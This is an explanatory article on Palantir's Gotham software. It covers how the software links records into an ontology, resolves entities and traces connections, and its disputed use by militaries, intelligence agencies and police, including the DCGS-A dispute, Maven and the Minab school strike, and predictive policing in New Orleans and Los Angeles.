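# Palantir Gotham: how it works, who uses it and what is disputed

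## What is Palantir Gotham, and how does it connect separate records?

Palantir Gotham is software that joins an organisation's separate records into one searchable network of people, places, things and events. Palantir Technologies, an American company founded in 2003, built it with US intelligence analysts and released it in 2008. Militaries, intelligence agencies, police forces and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have used it since. Large agencies often hold related records in separate systems, with an arrest in one database, a car registration in another and a phone number in a typed interview report. Without such software, an officer has to search each system in turn and notice the match unaided.

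Palantir modeled Gotham on fraud detection at PayPal, the online payments company. Peter Thiel, one of PayPal's founders, wanted to use similar technology against terrorism, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leak Reminds Us to Watch Palantir Because It Could Be Watching Us*. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, invested in Palantir in 2005, and The Generalist's *Palantir in 1 minute* reports that Palantir worked with CIA data from then until 2008. In-Q-Tel introduced the company to intelligence analysts, and Palantir revised the program for two years to meet their demands. Palantir based the program on the idea, set out in an early brief for customers, that people are best at finding patterns in information and computers are best at managing large amounts of it. Gotham therefore began as an aid to human analysts, who still had to judge what a pattern meant.

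### Turning files into objects

The customer supplies the data, a point Palantir makes when it answers critics of its work for ICE. Techdirt's *How Palantir Is Mapping Everyone's Data For The Government* (2025), by the researcher Nicole Bennett, describes Gotham as connecting the data an agency already has. Vice's *Revealed*, an article on a Gotham manual that Vice reporters got through a public-records request, points out that a police force will find bank records in Gotham only if it has already obtained them. In a 2013 brochure for police forces, Palantir listed jail and driving records, mugshots, calls for service, notes from street interviews and licence-plate readings among the usual sources.

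Gotham can import database tables, spreadsheets, PDFs and plain text. Users can attach photographs, video and biometric data to the record of the relevant person or thing. If a customer cannot copy an outside database, Gotham can query it instead.

These files do not share a vocabulary, so the customer has to define one. Palantir calls this vocabulary the ontology. It lists the kinds of object in the data, the properties each kind has and the ways objects can be linked. Palantir's early brief gives a person as an example of an object, the person's name as a property and a friendship as a link. One row of an arrest table might become a person, an arrest and a link between them marked "suspect". Every object is an entity (such as a person, vehicle or organisation), an event (such as a flight, meeting or arrest) or a document. A sample screen in the police manual shows 2,850,899 entities, including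 1,451,566 vehicles and 1,346,598 people. Free text needs more work because an analyst has to read a report and tag the names and places in it before they can become objects.

Customers can change the ontology after they have loaded their data. heise online's *Missing link* notes that the ontology determines what is visible, what is linked and what counts as relevant. Its examples of possible links include "knows", "was with", "witness" and "suspect". If an agency recorded all four as "connected to", it would be hard to tell a witness from a suspect by the link alone.

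Gotham stores the objects in what Palantir first called the Revisioning Database. Palantir's *Introduction* to the current programming interface calls it RevDB, an object database backed by a dynamic ontology. In the early brief, Palantir compares each object to a stack of cards. Each card records one addition, change or deletion, with its date, author, source and security level. Changing a phone number therefore adds a card instead of overwriting the old number, and an analyst who doubts a link can look up who made it and from what source.

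### Deciding which records describe the same person

Two databases that each mention a John Smith produce two objects, and a person or software has to decide whether they are the same man, a step called entity resolution. In the police manual, the officer does this by hand. The officer puts the candidate records on the screen and opens a histogram, a bar chart showing how many of the records share each value. Palantir advises starting with unique identifiers such as a Social Security or driving-licence number, and adds that records with the same name, date of birth and licence number "are probably for the same person". The officer checks the details, selects the records and clicks "Resolve", and Gotham combines them into one.

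Records that probably describe the same person may not, and a wrong merge gives each of two people the other's history. The Strategist's *Entity resolution* describes two accounts that share an email address, one registered to Bob Smith, born 07/09/1997, and the other to Robert E Smith, born 09/07/1977. They could be the same man if one date has its day and month swapped and a digit mistyped, or son and father if both dates are correct. The article suggests comparing other details, such as home address, IP address or device type. The home address would be little help if father and son live together.

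The opposite error is failing to link two records of the same person, which can happen when a surname is misspelt or a licence number changes. An officer who opens one record may then see an arrest but miss the court's later dismissal of the charge, which is in the other record.

Palantir's *Object resolution basics* explains how users can reverse a merge in Gotham. Suppose an analyst merges object 111111 with object 222222. Gotham keeps the first number as the identifier of the combined object and lists the second as one of its constituents. It also creates a third object, 333333, to hold later additions. Each original keeps its own history, so a user who spots a mistaken merge can separate the two again. Gotham can assign the later additions to either person, but an analyst who wrote "seen near the warehouse" on the combined record may no longer know which Smith it was. Correcting the database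 also does not update reports that users have already exported and shared.

### Searching and following links

According to the police manual, an officer starts a search by entering a case number or a suspect's name in a compulsory box for the search's purpose. The officer then enters all or part of a name, phone number or licence plate. For example, "Sam*" finds Sam, Samuel and Samantha. One query covers the records of the Los Angeles Police Department and the county sheriff. Users can also save a search and get an alert when a matching record arrives.

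A function called SearchAround shows an officer the objects linked to a given object. In the manual's example, the officer searches for a licence plate, merges the vehicle records that turn up, and runs SearchAround to find the people whom police reports connect to the car. These people aren't necessarily suspects, since they could include an owner who reported the car stolen.

Repeating this step is link analysis, and the number of people it reaches grows quickly. Suppose everyone in the data has 20 links and none of them overlap. The first step from a suspect reaches 20 people. Each of them has 19 links besides the one back to the suspect, so the second step adds 20 × 19 = 380 people, for a total of 400. A third step would add another 7,220. The true figure for people with 20 links would be lower, because friends tend to know each other's friends. But a link through a large employer or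 a block of flats can bring in hundreds of people at once. If an officer wrongly merges the suspect's record with another person's, the new record has 40 links and reaches 40 + 760 = 800 people in two steps, half of them through someone the suspect may never have met.

Gotham can display the results as a graph of objects joined by lines, a timeline of events, or a map of whatever has a location. On the map, an officer can draw a circle, a polygon or a route and search inside it, or look up licence-plate readings within a chosen distance of an address. Users can also add to the data with the current map application, Gaia. Palantir's *Create Ontology objects from Gaia* explains how to save a drawn shape, a point or a military symbol as an object in the ontology. Other analysts can then find that object. Saving objects this way requires both Gotham and Foundry, Palantir's general data platform.

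Analysts try out conjectures in a private workspace, then publish them for colleagues to search like any other source. This is useful in an agency where people change posts often, but it also means that an analyst can treat a colleague's guess as data. Analysts can still check the entry's author and source on the card behind it.

### ICE's "Jim Doe" scenario

An example from ICE shows most of these steps in order. On 8 May 2014, the agency showed slides to companies competing to build its Investigative Case Management system (ICM), a contract that Palantir won. The Intercept's *Palantir Provides the Engine for Donald Trump's Deportation Machine* (2017) describes the slides. In the example, a man called Jim Doe tries to drive into the United States, and border officers find contraband in the car. They call an ICE investigator, who queries ICM and gets records of Doe's vehicle, business dealings,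 earlier arrests and previous border crossings.

With these in hand, the investigator questions Doe, who says he was carrying the goods for a man he knows only as "Caliber". ICM also holds information on Caliber, including a tattoo, which it uses to connect the nickname to a real name, Calvin Clark. The investigator opens a case file, and the case ends in a conviction. The record stays in the system, where other agents can find it and link it to new investigations.

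The slides told bidders what ICE required and show what an agency hoped to gain from joining its records, but they do not document a real investigation or what the finished product did. In the terms used above, the nickname, the tattoo and the legal name are properties of one object, so an investigator who knows one can find the others. Bennett lists tattoos among the characteristics by which Gotham users can search for people, so this part of the scenario is realistic. But it is tidier than a real case would be, because somebody had to have recorded Clark's tattoo at an earlier encounter, and the tattoo had to be unusual enough to identify one man. With a common design, the investigator would have had a list of people to check.

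### Access controls and audit logs

Once an agency has joined its records, it has to stop users from finding data they have no right to see, and its own administrators set the limits. In a white paper on privacy, Palantir (2024) describes security markings that administrators can apply to data when it arrives, down to a single table cell, and that stay with the data when someone copies or transforms it. Administrators can also tie access to a stated purpose or require users to give a reason before exporting a file. The paper deals mainly with Foundry, but Palantir writes that the features exist "in some form" in Gotham.

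The platforms also keep an append-only audit log of what each user does, so the system can add entries but not alter old ones. In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Palantir (2026) called the log "indelible" and said that each customer's copy of the software is legally, technically and operationally distinct from every other customer's. A log does not prevent misuse, and it reveals misuse only if someone at the agency reads it. The compulsory purpose box has a similar weakness, since entering a case number does not prove that the search was for that case.

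Configuration details can unintentionally widen access. For example, when a Gaia user turns a drawing into an object with a classification marking, the object inherits the map's marking but not the group restrictions in the map's sharing settings. Someone who shares a map with a small team could therefore create an object that many more colleagues can open.

The FBI made a simpler mistake in the case of Virgil Griffith, a technologist who had given a talk on cryptocurrency in North Korea. In March 2020 the bureau obtained a search warrant for data from Griffith's Facebook and Twitter accounts, and it loaded the results into a Palantir system, according to The Daily Beast's *FBI Screwup Lets Agents Access Information They Weren't Supposed to See*. (Press reports identify the software only as Palantir's; Gotham is the product Palantir sells for this kind of work.) Only the prosecution team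 should have had access. But Manhattan's acting federal prosecutor, Audrey Strauss, told the judge in a letter that the data had mistakenly been tagged "unrestricted" when it was loaded, and that four FBI employees outside the case had viewed it over 15 months, Raphael Satter reported for Reuters in August 2021.

According to the letter, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Palantir Misconfiguration Allowed Unauthorized FBI Access* (2021), the four were three analysts and a special agent from offices not handling the case, and all were working on other investigations. The Daily Beast reported that the agent was looking into someone who had talked to Griffith online, which is the kind of connection the software is designed to find.

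Palantir denied that its platform was at fault. Its spokeswoman, Lisa Gordon, told Reuters that the FBI had rigorous rules for protecting search warrant results and that the user had not followed them. According to the prosecutors' letter, quoted in Proteus Cyber's *FBI Palantir glitch allowed unauthorized access to private data*, the default setting opened newly loaded data to all FBI staff with access to the platform. Both accounts can be true. The software enforced the setting it had, but because the default was open, one forgotten step exposed the file across the bureau. Under a closed default, the same lapse would at worst have locked colleagues out of the file. The four employees told prosecutors they did not recall using the material, and Strauss's office began checking whether the same thing had happened in other cases.

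Larger systems make such lapses harder to avoid. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Compartmentation is hard, but the Big Data playbook makes it harder still* (2017), a post on a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, argues that it is tolerable for twenty staff at a medical practice to see the records of ten thousand patients, but that things go wrong when a national system opens every patient's record to every doctor and nurse. Intelligence agencies try to avoid the problem by confining sensitive material to a handful of people, but according to the post, such compartments are difficult to build and maintain.

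### Gotham, Foundry, Maven and AIP

Gotham is separate from Foundry, which serves companies and civil agencies, though press reports often treat Palantir's products as one. Government Technology's *Palantir Reveals Business Details Before Going Public*, which summarises the company's 2020 stock-market filing, describes Gotham as a product for end users who work together on a problem and Foundry as one with more tools for developers and data analysts. The two overlap because customers often run Gotham on top of Foundry.

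Palantir's *Enable Gotham integration through type mapping* describes one way to connect Foundry to Gotham. An administrator picks a type of object in Foundry, enables access from Gotham and categorises the type as an entity, event or document. Foundry automatically maps properties that several object types already share, but it maps others only if the administrator selects them. Foundry's access controls and classifications carry over to Gotham. Once an administrator has enabled type mapping for an ontology, nobody can disable it. Customers who have Palantir's Map Rendering Service can skip this procedure and use Foundry objects in Gotham directly. An agency may therefore keep its data in Foundry and search it in Gotham, and an outsider would struggle to tell which product performed which task.

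The Maven Smart System is a separate military product for fusing sensor data and managing targets. Gotham's programming interface also includes target boards and high-priority target lists, according to the index that accompanies Palantir's *Map basics*, so a targeting function alone does not identify a system as Maven.

Palantir's customers use its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) to build AI agents and automations. Gotham used AI before it had language models. The 2020 filing mentioned an application called Ava that used AI to look for patterns in large data sets. With language models, software can also work through the ontology itself. According to Palantir's *The Ontology system*, a function driven by a language model can supply the logic for an action instead of a fixed rule, and AI agents work with the same objects as human staff. An agent gets its permissions from either a human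 user or the project it belongs to.

AIP is an optional addition to Gotham. In 2025, heise online treated AI functions as something that several German police forces could easily add to their Palantir systems. An agent with the right permissions could take over steps that the police manual assigns to an officer, such as running a search or proposing that two records belong to one person. The permissions control which records the agent can open but don't ensure that its matches are correct, so the customer still has to decide who checks a merge before others rely on it.

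## What have militaries and intelligence agencies used Gotham for, and how well has it worked?

American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan used Palantir's software to work out where insurgents were likely to plant roadside bombs. Each explosion has a place and a time, and may also be linked to a type of detonator, a fingerprint or an informant's report. An analyst can map earlier attacks, look for stretches of road and hours of the day that recur, and follow links from the bombs to the people who made them. The analyst, rather than the software, then infers from the pattern where attacks are likely. The software appears simply as "Palantir" in press reports and Army documents of the time, but Gotham, first sold as Palantir Government, was the product the company made for such customers.

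### Afghanistan and the dispute over DCGS-A

The Army had its own system for the job, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), which was supposed to connect hundreds of intelligence sources. Many units in Afghanistan preferred Palantir. In emails obtained by The Washington Times (2012), an intelligence officer with the 82nd Airborne Division wrote that DCGS-A had "continuously overpromised and failed to deliver", while "Palantir actually works". The division had to press the Army for permission to buy it, and acquisition officials wrote to one another about "our efforts to turn off" the funding. The Army later denied trying to keep Palantir out of the war zone, Inside Defense reported.

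In February 2012 General Raymond Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, ordered the Army Test and Evaluation Command to assess Palantir. The command's 50-page report, dated 25 April, praised the software and recommended installing more of it in Afghanistan and setting up formal training classes. The command then withdrew the report and issued a less favourable one in May, and recipients were instructed by memo to destroy every copy of the first. The May version left out both recommendations and a paragraph on how Palantir let soldiers search several databases at once, including British intelligence. It also moved a supervisor's complaint that DCGS-A was "overcomplicated" from the recommendations to a collection of comments at the back.

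One Army official told colleagues that the first report contained inaccuracies. Odierno had a general, William Grisoli, investigate. Grisoli found no improper influence by the Army's intelligence directorate, which backed DCGS-A. But according to a November 2012 Washington Times account of his report, a senior official in the directorate complained about the server recommendation on 12 May, and the testing command said the next day that it was withdrawing the first report. Duncan Hunter, a congressman from California, where Palantir then had its headquarters, called this undue influence. The dates suggest that the complaint prompted the withdrawal, but they don't show whether the deleted passages were wrong.

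Even the April report is limited evidence of how well the software worked. Its findings came from interviews with soldiers, so they show that users liked Palantir, not how many more bombs it helped them find. A June 2013 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has the same limitation. Special Operations Command and the Marine Corps had chosen Palantir after finding it "easy to use" and "effective" in Afghanistan, according to Military.com's *Special Forces, Marines Embrace Palantir Software* (2013). Ease of use matters in a war zone, but testing Hunter's suggestion that earlier delivery could have saved lives would require casualty figures for comparable units with and without the software. Neither the interviews nor the auditors' summary provides them.

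The evidence against DCGS-A was firmer. The Army tested it under field-like conditions in May and June 2012, and the Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, rated it "not effective, not suitable, and not survivable", according to DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System*. Some officers disagreed. In December 2012, The Washington Times reported that Colonel Dave Pendall, who had used the system in eastern Afghanistan, had told reporters that it met his requirements. DCGS-A's failure did not show that Palantir could replace it, because DCGS-A had to handle far more sources.

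In 2016 Palantir sued the Army, which was preparing to commission a new custom version of DCGS-A. The US Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Army had broken procurement law by not properly checking whether a commercial product could do the job. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2018, but neither court decided whose software was better.

The Army compared two vendors' products more directly in a limited user test in 2018. According to DOT&E, it chose one based on the results and then addressed problems the test had exposed. In March 2019 it chose Palantir over Raytheon for a contract worth more than $800 million. This is better evidence than the interviews from Afghanistan because soldiers tried both products and the Army had to choose between them.

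It is still unclear whether the software gives commanders a correct picture. Palantir is also the main contractor for Capability Drop 2, the next version of DCGS-A. In its 2022 report, DOT&E wrote that the Army's planned surveys, interviews, observations and screenshots were "not adequate to determine the accuracy or completeness" of what the system showed. A decade after the destroyed report, the Army was still planning to rely heavily on users' opinions. A year later, DOT&E found that the Army had run an operational test only of the new version's cyber defences.

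### GCHQ, the NSA and Karp's denial

Intelligence agencies publish even less about their tools than armies do, and the best record of how they used Palantir comes from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Intercept reported on them in 2017 in *How Peter Thiel's Palantir Helped the NSA Spy on the Whole World*. Staff of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, saw Palantir demonstrate its software at a conference in 2008, using a made-up case about a violent sect. They came back "very impressed", but worried about the cost, about becoming "utterly dependent on a commercial product", and about how much Palantir had published on its website about intelligence analysis.

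A GCHQ team later reviewed 14 systems, including products from Lockheed Martin and Detica, and chose Palantir. A plug-in called Kite converted files and databases into a format Palantir could load, and GCHQ could add its own fields and schedule repeat imports. Another tool, XKEYSCORE Helper, imported results from XKEYSCORE, the NSA's system for searching intercepted internet traffic. The Intercept gives the example of an analyst who pulls every internet address in Moscow and Tehran that visited a certain website at a certain minute. In Palantir, the analyst could then look for other connections among those addresses or plot them on a map.

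One analyst wrote that reviewing three days of activity in Palantir instead of XKEYSCORE cut the initial analysis time "by at least 50%". This estimate was quoted in a presentation full of praise for the software, and it doesn't measure the quality of the finished analysis. A GCHQ committee worried that Palantir offered so many paths that analysts would stray from the question they had been set. The committee suggested hiding some features until an analyst was skilled enough to use them.

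In September 2025 Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said on the *All-In* podcast that its software was the technology least suited to abusing civil liberties, and that this was why Palantir "could never get the NSA or the FBI to actually buy our product". The Intercept contrasted this with the Snowden documents, which show that GCHQ used Palantir on data from an NSA system. The evidence about the NSA's own use is less direct. Files from an internal NSA reference site mention a "Palantir Classification Helper" and a tool that apparently converted an NSA target database into Palantir's format. These files suggest that NSA staff worked with the software, but don't show that the agency bought it.

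Palantir's relationship with the NSA was evidently troubled. BuzzFeed News reported in 2017, citing an internal presentation by Karp, that the company's work with the agency had ended in 2015. Karp may therefore be right that the NSA was a reluctant customer, but Palantir did work with it before then. His statement is harder to defend for the FBI, which loaded Virgil Griffith's data into a Palantir system in 2020. Karp also said the agencies were reluctant because of the software's safeguards, whereas GCHQ's recorded doubts were about money, dependence and publicity. Palantir did not respond when The Intercept asked about the discrepancy.

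The popular claim that Palantir found Osama bin Laden, whom US forces killed in Pakistan in 2011, is unproven. Public accounts of the hunt centre on a courier, whom the CIA identified from detainees' statements and intercepted calls and then tracked to bin Laden's house. The CIA was an early Palantir customer, so its analysts may well have had some of those records in the software. But crediting Palantir with the discovery would require evidence of a search or link that analysts would otherwise have missed, and neither the CIA nor Palantir has made any public.

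### Ukraine

Ukraine's armed forces are among Gotham's foreign customers. Palantir's software takes in satellite images, drone footage, open-source material and reports from the ground. An officer might see on one map that a satellite detected heat where a drone operator reported a gun. The officer can then judge whether both sightings are of the same weapon, and decide whether to fire and with what. Karp told Reuters in early 2023 that Palantir was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine.

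Karp was describing his own product, and the Ukrainian officials who have praised it depend on the company's continued help. The software's contribution would also be hard to isolate. A battery might destroy more guns after its officers start using Palantir partly because it also has better drones, more shells or new satellite images. An estimate would need a record of the targets the software helped to find, including the wrong ones, and Karp's claim came with no such record. Ukraine probably uses Palantir heavily for targeting, but how much difference this has made is unknown.

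### Maven, NATO and European dependence

The US military now does much of its targeting in the Maven Smart System, which is built on Palantir's platform but is a separate product from Gotham. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Computer-vision models search drone and satellite images and draw a yellow box around a possible target. A user selects it and compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Maven also includes language models, which the AI company Anthropic supplied until 2026.

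In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff. This is strong evidence that Maven saves labour. But an exercise has no civilians to hit by mistake, so it provides little evidence of what happens when the system marks the wrong target.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's vision algorithms reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where US forces introduced them in December 2017. Palantir joined the project only after Google withdrew in 2018, so the earliest strikes are not evidence of how well Palantir's software works. The analysis also describes the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven's algorithms correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed,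 but could not identify who was inside. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected.

The Pentagon made Maven a permanent budget programme in March 2026. NATO bought its own version in 2025, and Poland has bought Maven too. The German armed forces have refused to let a contractor operate their national system. Better software would not resolve their concern about control, because a contractor that runs a military system may be able to see its data or interrupt its service.

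France has had the same worry about Gotham for years. Its domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, adopted Gotham after the Paris attacks of November 2015, according to Ynetnews' *France moves to cut Palantir ties in tech sovereignty push*. In a written question to the interior minister, the left-wing deputy Aurélien Saintoul (2026) complained that the agency had sought a replacement in 2022 but renewed with Palantir anyway. In June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the DGSI would switch to ArgonOS, made by the French firm ChapsVision. He said France must not depend on partners "capable of turning off the tap", NDTV reported.

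Palantir had announced a three-year renewal with the DGSI only six months earlier, according to The Next Web's *France's intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival*, and the company said the contract was still fully in force. The prime minister's office expects the switch to take several years, according to Landauro's *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says*. The DGSI's decision is therefore poor evidence that Gotham performed badly. If anything, the renewals suggest that the agency found Gotham hard to do without, which is what GCHQ had feared in 2008.

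### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours, but the published accounts do not mention Gotham.

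The first explanations for the strike conflicted. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one person familiar with the strike had told reporters the building was on the target list as a factory, while another had said there was an arms depot in the area. The same month, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people working with outdated information.

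Bloomberg's reporting, summarised by Torpey, gives the fullest account so far and relies on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. US databases listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, although a wall apparently separated the school from the base by 2017 and the school had its own website. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The old entry was fed into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day.

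Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, the officials said, though it is unclear why they thought it would. Software that joins records can't flag a contradiction when one of the records is missing. Maven could have flagged an old entry if someone had built it to do so. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90% in recent years, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site before the launch.

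Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, however, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. So the company was able to build such a check, even if its contract had not required one. The officials' complaint was about how people used the software and what they wrongly believed it did, so "humans, not AI" is too simple a verdict.

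The Pentagon has not published its report. Lawmakers say that the officer in charge submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. More than 120 House Democrats and 46 senators wrote in March demanding an explanation of the strike, and the House letter asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. The Pentagon had still not answered publicly by late September. Without the report, outsiders can't tell what Maven displayed about the site or how long anyone looked at it. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. President Trump had blamed Iran in March and later said that nobody might ever know what happened.

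### Palantir's case for arming Western governments

Palantir defends its military work as a duty. In April 2026 it published a manifesto that condenses *The Technological Republic*, a 2025 book by Karp and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. They argue that someone will build AI weapons whatever Western engineers decide, so the choice is who builds them and for what purpose. They also say technology companies owe their success to the countries that protect them and should help defend those countries. Palantir also says its systems keep humans in charge of targeting.

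If the premise about rival states is right, democracies have a reason to own such weapons, but it does not show that a given system is ready for use or that a given war is just. A customer can also use a tool bought to deter China or Russia in a war its supplier never discussed.

Minab also casts doubt on the promise of human oversight, because a person who approves a target without the time or information to question it adds little protection. According to the officials, people were involved but trusted the software too much, and the pace left less time for additional confirmations. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, though that was not the time available for each check, since many people work in parallel and planners prepare some targets long in advance.

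It is also hard to establish who is responsible. When the BBC asked Palantir's Louis Mosley about this, he replied, "That's not our role", and said that the military organisations that use Maven are accountable, according to Dataconomy. A supplier can't review every strike, but in this case the customer has kept its own findings secret. Brian Hudson objects in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no rule requires the Pentagon to respond to grave civilian harm by pausing, allowing an independent audit and accounting publicly for what happened.

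A supplier could try to write such terms into its contracts, though this carries some commercial risk. CSIS recounts that when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Palantir has instead changed its sales pitch, which by November 2026 emphasised civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

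Critics also connect Palantir with Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems used in Gaza. +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army used Lavender to mark people as suspected militants and Gospel to propose buildings to bomb. Palantir denies any part in either system, and the magazine's reporting attributes them to the Israeli military itself. In January 2024, the company agreed to supply Israel's defence ministry with technology for the war. Its denial covers Lavender and Gospel but does not address which Palantir products the ministry uses, or for what.

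## What have police forces done with Gotham, and what did courts and auditors find?

Police officers use Gotham mostly to search records, and the best arguments for it are cases in which a search found something they would probably have missed. The sociologist Sarah Brayne collected several such cases while studying the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) for two and a half years. *Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne, 2017) describes how officers investigated thefts of copper wire at three sites. They drew a circle around each site in Palantir, entered the times of the thefts, and looked for licence plates that cameras had read near all three, which led them to the car.

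In another case, someone dumped a body near a remote tourist attraction that had a plate reader. The reader had recorded three cars around that time, from Utah, New Mexico and Compton, a city just south of Los Angeles. The police assumed the Compton car was the most likely to be involved and looked up its registered owner in a gang database. It listed the owner as a member of a gang at war with the victim's, which helped the police get a search warrant and make an arrest. This reasoning is weaker than in the copper case, because few innocent drivers would pass three theft sites at the right times. The Compton car had passed only one place, and gang databases contain mistakes.

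Both are success stories that officers told a researcher, and they don't show how often a similar search points to the wrong car. Brayne nonetheless considered tools such as plate readers "plainly useful", according to a review of her later book in the legal scholarship journal Jotwell. Police use of the software is more controversial when officers are deciding whom to watch before there is a crime to solve.

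### New Orleans

In February 2012 Mayor Mitch Landrieu of New Orleans signed an agreement that gave the city's public agencies free use of Palantir's platform. Police forces can pay millions of dollars a year for such software, but Palantir provided it as philanthropy, so the agreement never went through public procurement. James Carville, a Democratic strategist and paid adviser to Palantir, said the project was entirely his idea. The journalist Ali Winston uncovered the details in a 2018 investigation for The Verge, which Type Investigations also published.

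The police searched records of ballistics, gangs, parole, jail phone calls and calls for service. They also searched field interview cards, which officers fill in after an encounter even if they make no arrest. The police chief, Ronal Serpas, had made the number of cards a measure of officers' performance, and officers completed over 70,000 in 2011 and 2012. An officer could therefore have filled in a card to raise their count, rather than because someone had behaved suspiciously.

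After a shooting, an analyst would use link analysis to find people connected to the victim through these cards, traffic stops or police reports. Jeff Asher, a former CIA analyst, ran this work from 2013 to 2015. He and his colleagues covered every shooting from 2011 to 2013, fatal or not, and listed about 3,900 people they considered most likely to shoot someone or be shot.

The list supplied names for a programme called CeaseFire. The police and social services picked people who were in jail or under court supervision and required them to attend a "call-in", where officials threatened them with prosecution if they reoffended and offered help with training and work. Of the 308 people who attended between October 2012 and March 2017, 32 got a job through a referral, seven completed vocational training and 50 were later detained. The threats were more substantial than the help. Prosecutors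 indicted 83 alleged gang members in the 16 months to March 2014.

Jason Williams, the council's president, and Susan Guidry, who chaired its criminal justice committee, had not heard of the arrangement until The Verge showed them documents. Several defence lawyers said they had never seen a Palantir analysis in the evidence prosecutors gave them. In the trial of Evans Lewis, an alleged gang member, the government handed over more than 60,000 pages, none of which mentioned the partnership, according to a source familiar with the case. If police did use the software in a case like this, the defence would have had no chance to question the links it displayed.

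A writer for the ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, had heard a presentation on the programme at a big data conference, and recalled that Palantir and city officials had occasionally discussed it in public. The ACLU argued that this made a formal approval process more necessary, because council members could hardly be expected to follow specialist conferences. Two weeks after the investigation appeared, the mayor's office said it would not renew the agreement. It told the New Orleans Times-Picayune that the police no longer used the technology in day-to-day operations.

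### Did the list predict who would be shot?

At Palantir's internal conference in 2014, Asher said, "We can identify 30-40% of shooting victims." If New Orleans had a hypothetical 400 shooting victims in a year, 120 to 160 of them would be on the list by Asher's figure. They would make up about 3 to 4% of the list's 3,900 names, so about 96 to 97% of the people on it would not be shot that year.

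The list could still be informative. The police said their risk database covered about 1% of the city's population. If that 1% accounts for 30 to 40% of victims, people in it are 30 to 40 times as likely to be shot as the average resident. That is a good reason to offer them help, but it gives little reason to treat any one of them as a future gunman, particularly as Asher's claim was about victims.

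The figure also depends on when the analysts made the list, which they built from the shootings of 2011 to 2013. If two friends were shot in separate incidents in 2012, each would be on the list because of the other, and counting them as "identified" would show only that the analysts could find past victims in existing records. A proper test would freeze the list on a set date, count how many later victims were on it, and compare it with a simpler list, such as everyone with a recent gun arrest. The Verge reported no such test.

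Carville claimed in January 2014 that the murder rate had fallen by about a third since the project began. Nicholas Corsaro, a criminologist at the University of Cincinnati, helped evaluate CeaseFire and found that homicides fell across the city when it started in November 2012. But the Central City neighbourhoods it targeted, where any effect should have been clearest, had no statistically significant decline at that time. Corsaro and his colleague Robin Engel had helped design the police gang database without knowing that it fed Palantir's software, so their evaluation could not separate the software's effect from that of the call-ins or the indictments.

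The fall didn't last, either. Serpas said things were "starting to slide" before he left in August 2014, although the police still had the software. The same month, a Palantir marketing executive wrote to the Chicago police about "our proven outcomes in supporting homicide reduction in New Orleans". Chicago, which had its own system for scoring people, did not buy the software.

Palantir disputes that any of this was predictive policing. Courtney Bowman, a civil liberties engineer at the company, told the ACLU that the project never involved opaque algorithms, statistical models, machine learning or AI. Bowman also denied The Verge's report that Palantir had scraped social media in bulk, and said police used posts only case by case. Bowman's emails from the time partly support this account. When a police analyst asked in 2016 for help ranking people by their risk of being involved in a shooting,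 Bowman objected that a score would lend "the veneer of quantitative certainty" to what should be a human judgement.

The New Orleans list of 3,900 names fits the usual meaning of predictive policing, which is using past data to work out which people or places have the highest risk of crime. Analysts there followed links by hand, whereas a computer calculated the scores in Chicago, but an analyst's predictions need testing as much as an algorithm's.

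### Los Angeles and Operation LASER

The LAPD scored people under Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration), which began in 2011 and which its designers compared to surgery that removes tumours. Analysts in each police area awarded five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, an earlier arrest with a handgun and a violent crime on record. They added one point for each police contact in the previous two years. The 12 people with the highest totals became the area's "chronic offenders". Analysts used Palantir to check their histories and to produce bulletins with their photographs, addresses and vehicles. From 2017, analysts awarded five points for every recent violent-crime arrest and gun incident, instead of a single five points for having any.

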